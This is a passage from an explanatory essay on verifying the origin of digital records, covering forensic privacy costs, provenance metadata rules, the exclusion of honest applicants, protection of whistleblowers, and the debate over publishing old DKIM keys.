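All of this depends on having the device. Courts often see only a screenshot, and by the time anyone disputes it, the phone may be broken or sold. Anyone who expects a dispute should therefore keep the phone and a full backup, even if the screenshots seem clear.

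### What records of origin cost

An examiner who copies a phone to verify six messages may also copy medical information, photographs and conversations with people unconnected to the case. Giving a lender access to a bank account can reveal far more than the one balance it needs. Both sides can agree to limit the search to one conversation or a few dates, but a narrow search may miss evidence of forgery. In a minor dispute, the intrusion may be worse than the risk of a mistake.

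Credentials can also compromise privacy if they record who took a picture and where. California prohibits an AI company's checking tool from showing someone's personal information without their express consent. The consent notice must warn that the information becomes part of the file's "permanent digital footprint" and that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation. The EU code encourages companies to leave private details out of the metadata, or to store them separately when they're needed.

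A rule that trusted only signed or directly fetched records would exclude many honest people. Suppose 20 of a lender's 1,000 applicants are forgers, and one in ten of the 980 honest applicants can't supply such a record because they're paid in cash or use a small foreign bank. Rejecting everyone without such a record would stop all 20 forgers but also turn away 98 honest people. The lender would do better to examine those 118 applications by hand, for example by calling employers on phone numbers it finds independently.

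Anonymous sources have the most to lose from tests of origin. A whistleblower who photographs a genuine document may have to remove the picture's credentials to avoid being identified, which makes it look more like a forgery. A journalist can reduce the problem by checking the original privately and publishing a copy without the metadata. Readers then have to trust the journalist, as they always have with anonymous sources, and the source has to trust the journalist to protect the original file.

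Signatures can help a blackmailer. Because most email carries a DKIM signature, someone who steals messages can often prove that they're real. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in 2020 that Google should regularly publish its old DKIM keys for this reason. Anyone could then forge an old Gmail message with a valid signature, so a valid signature would be much weaker evidence that a stolen message was real. This would protect people with embarrassing secrets, but it would also make it harder for others to prove later that an old email was genuine.
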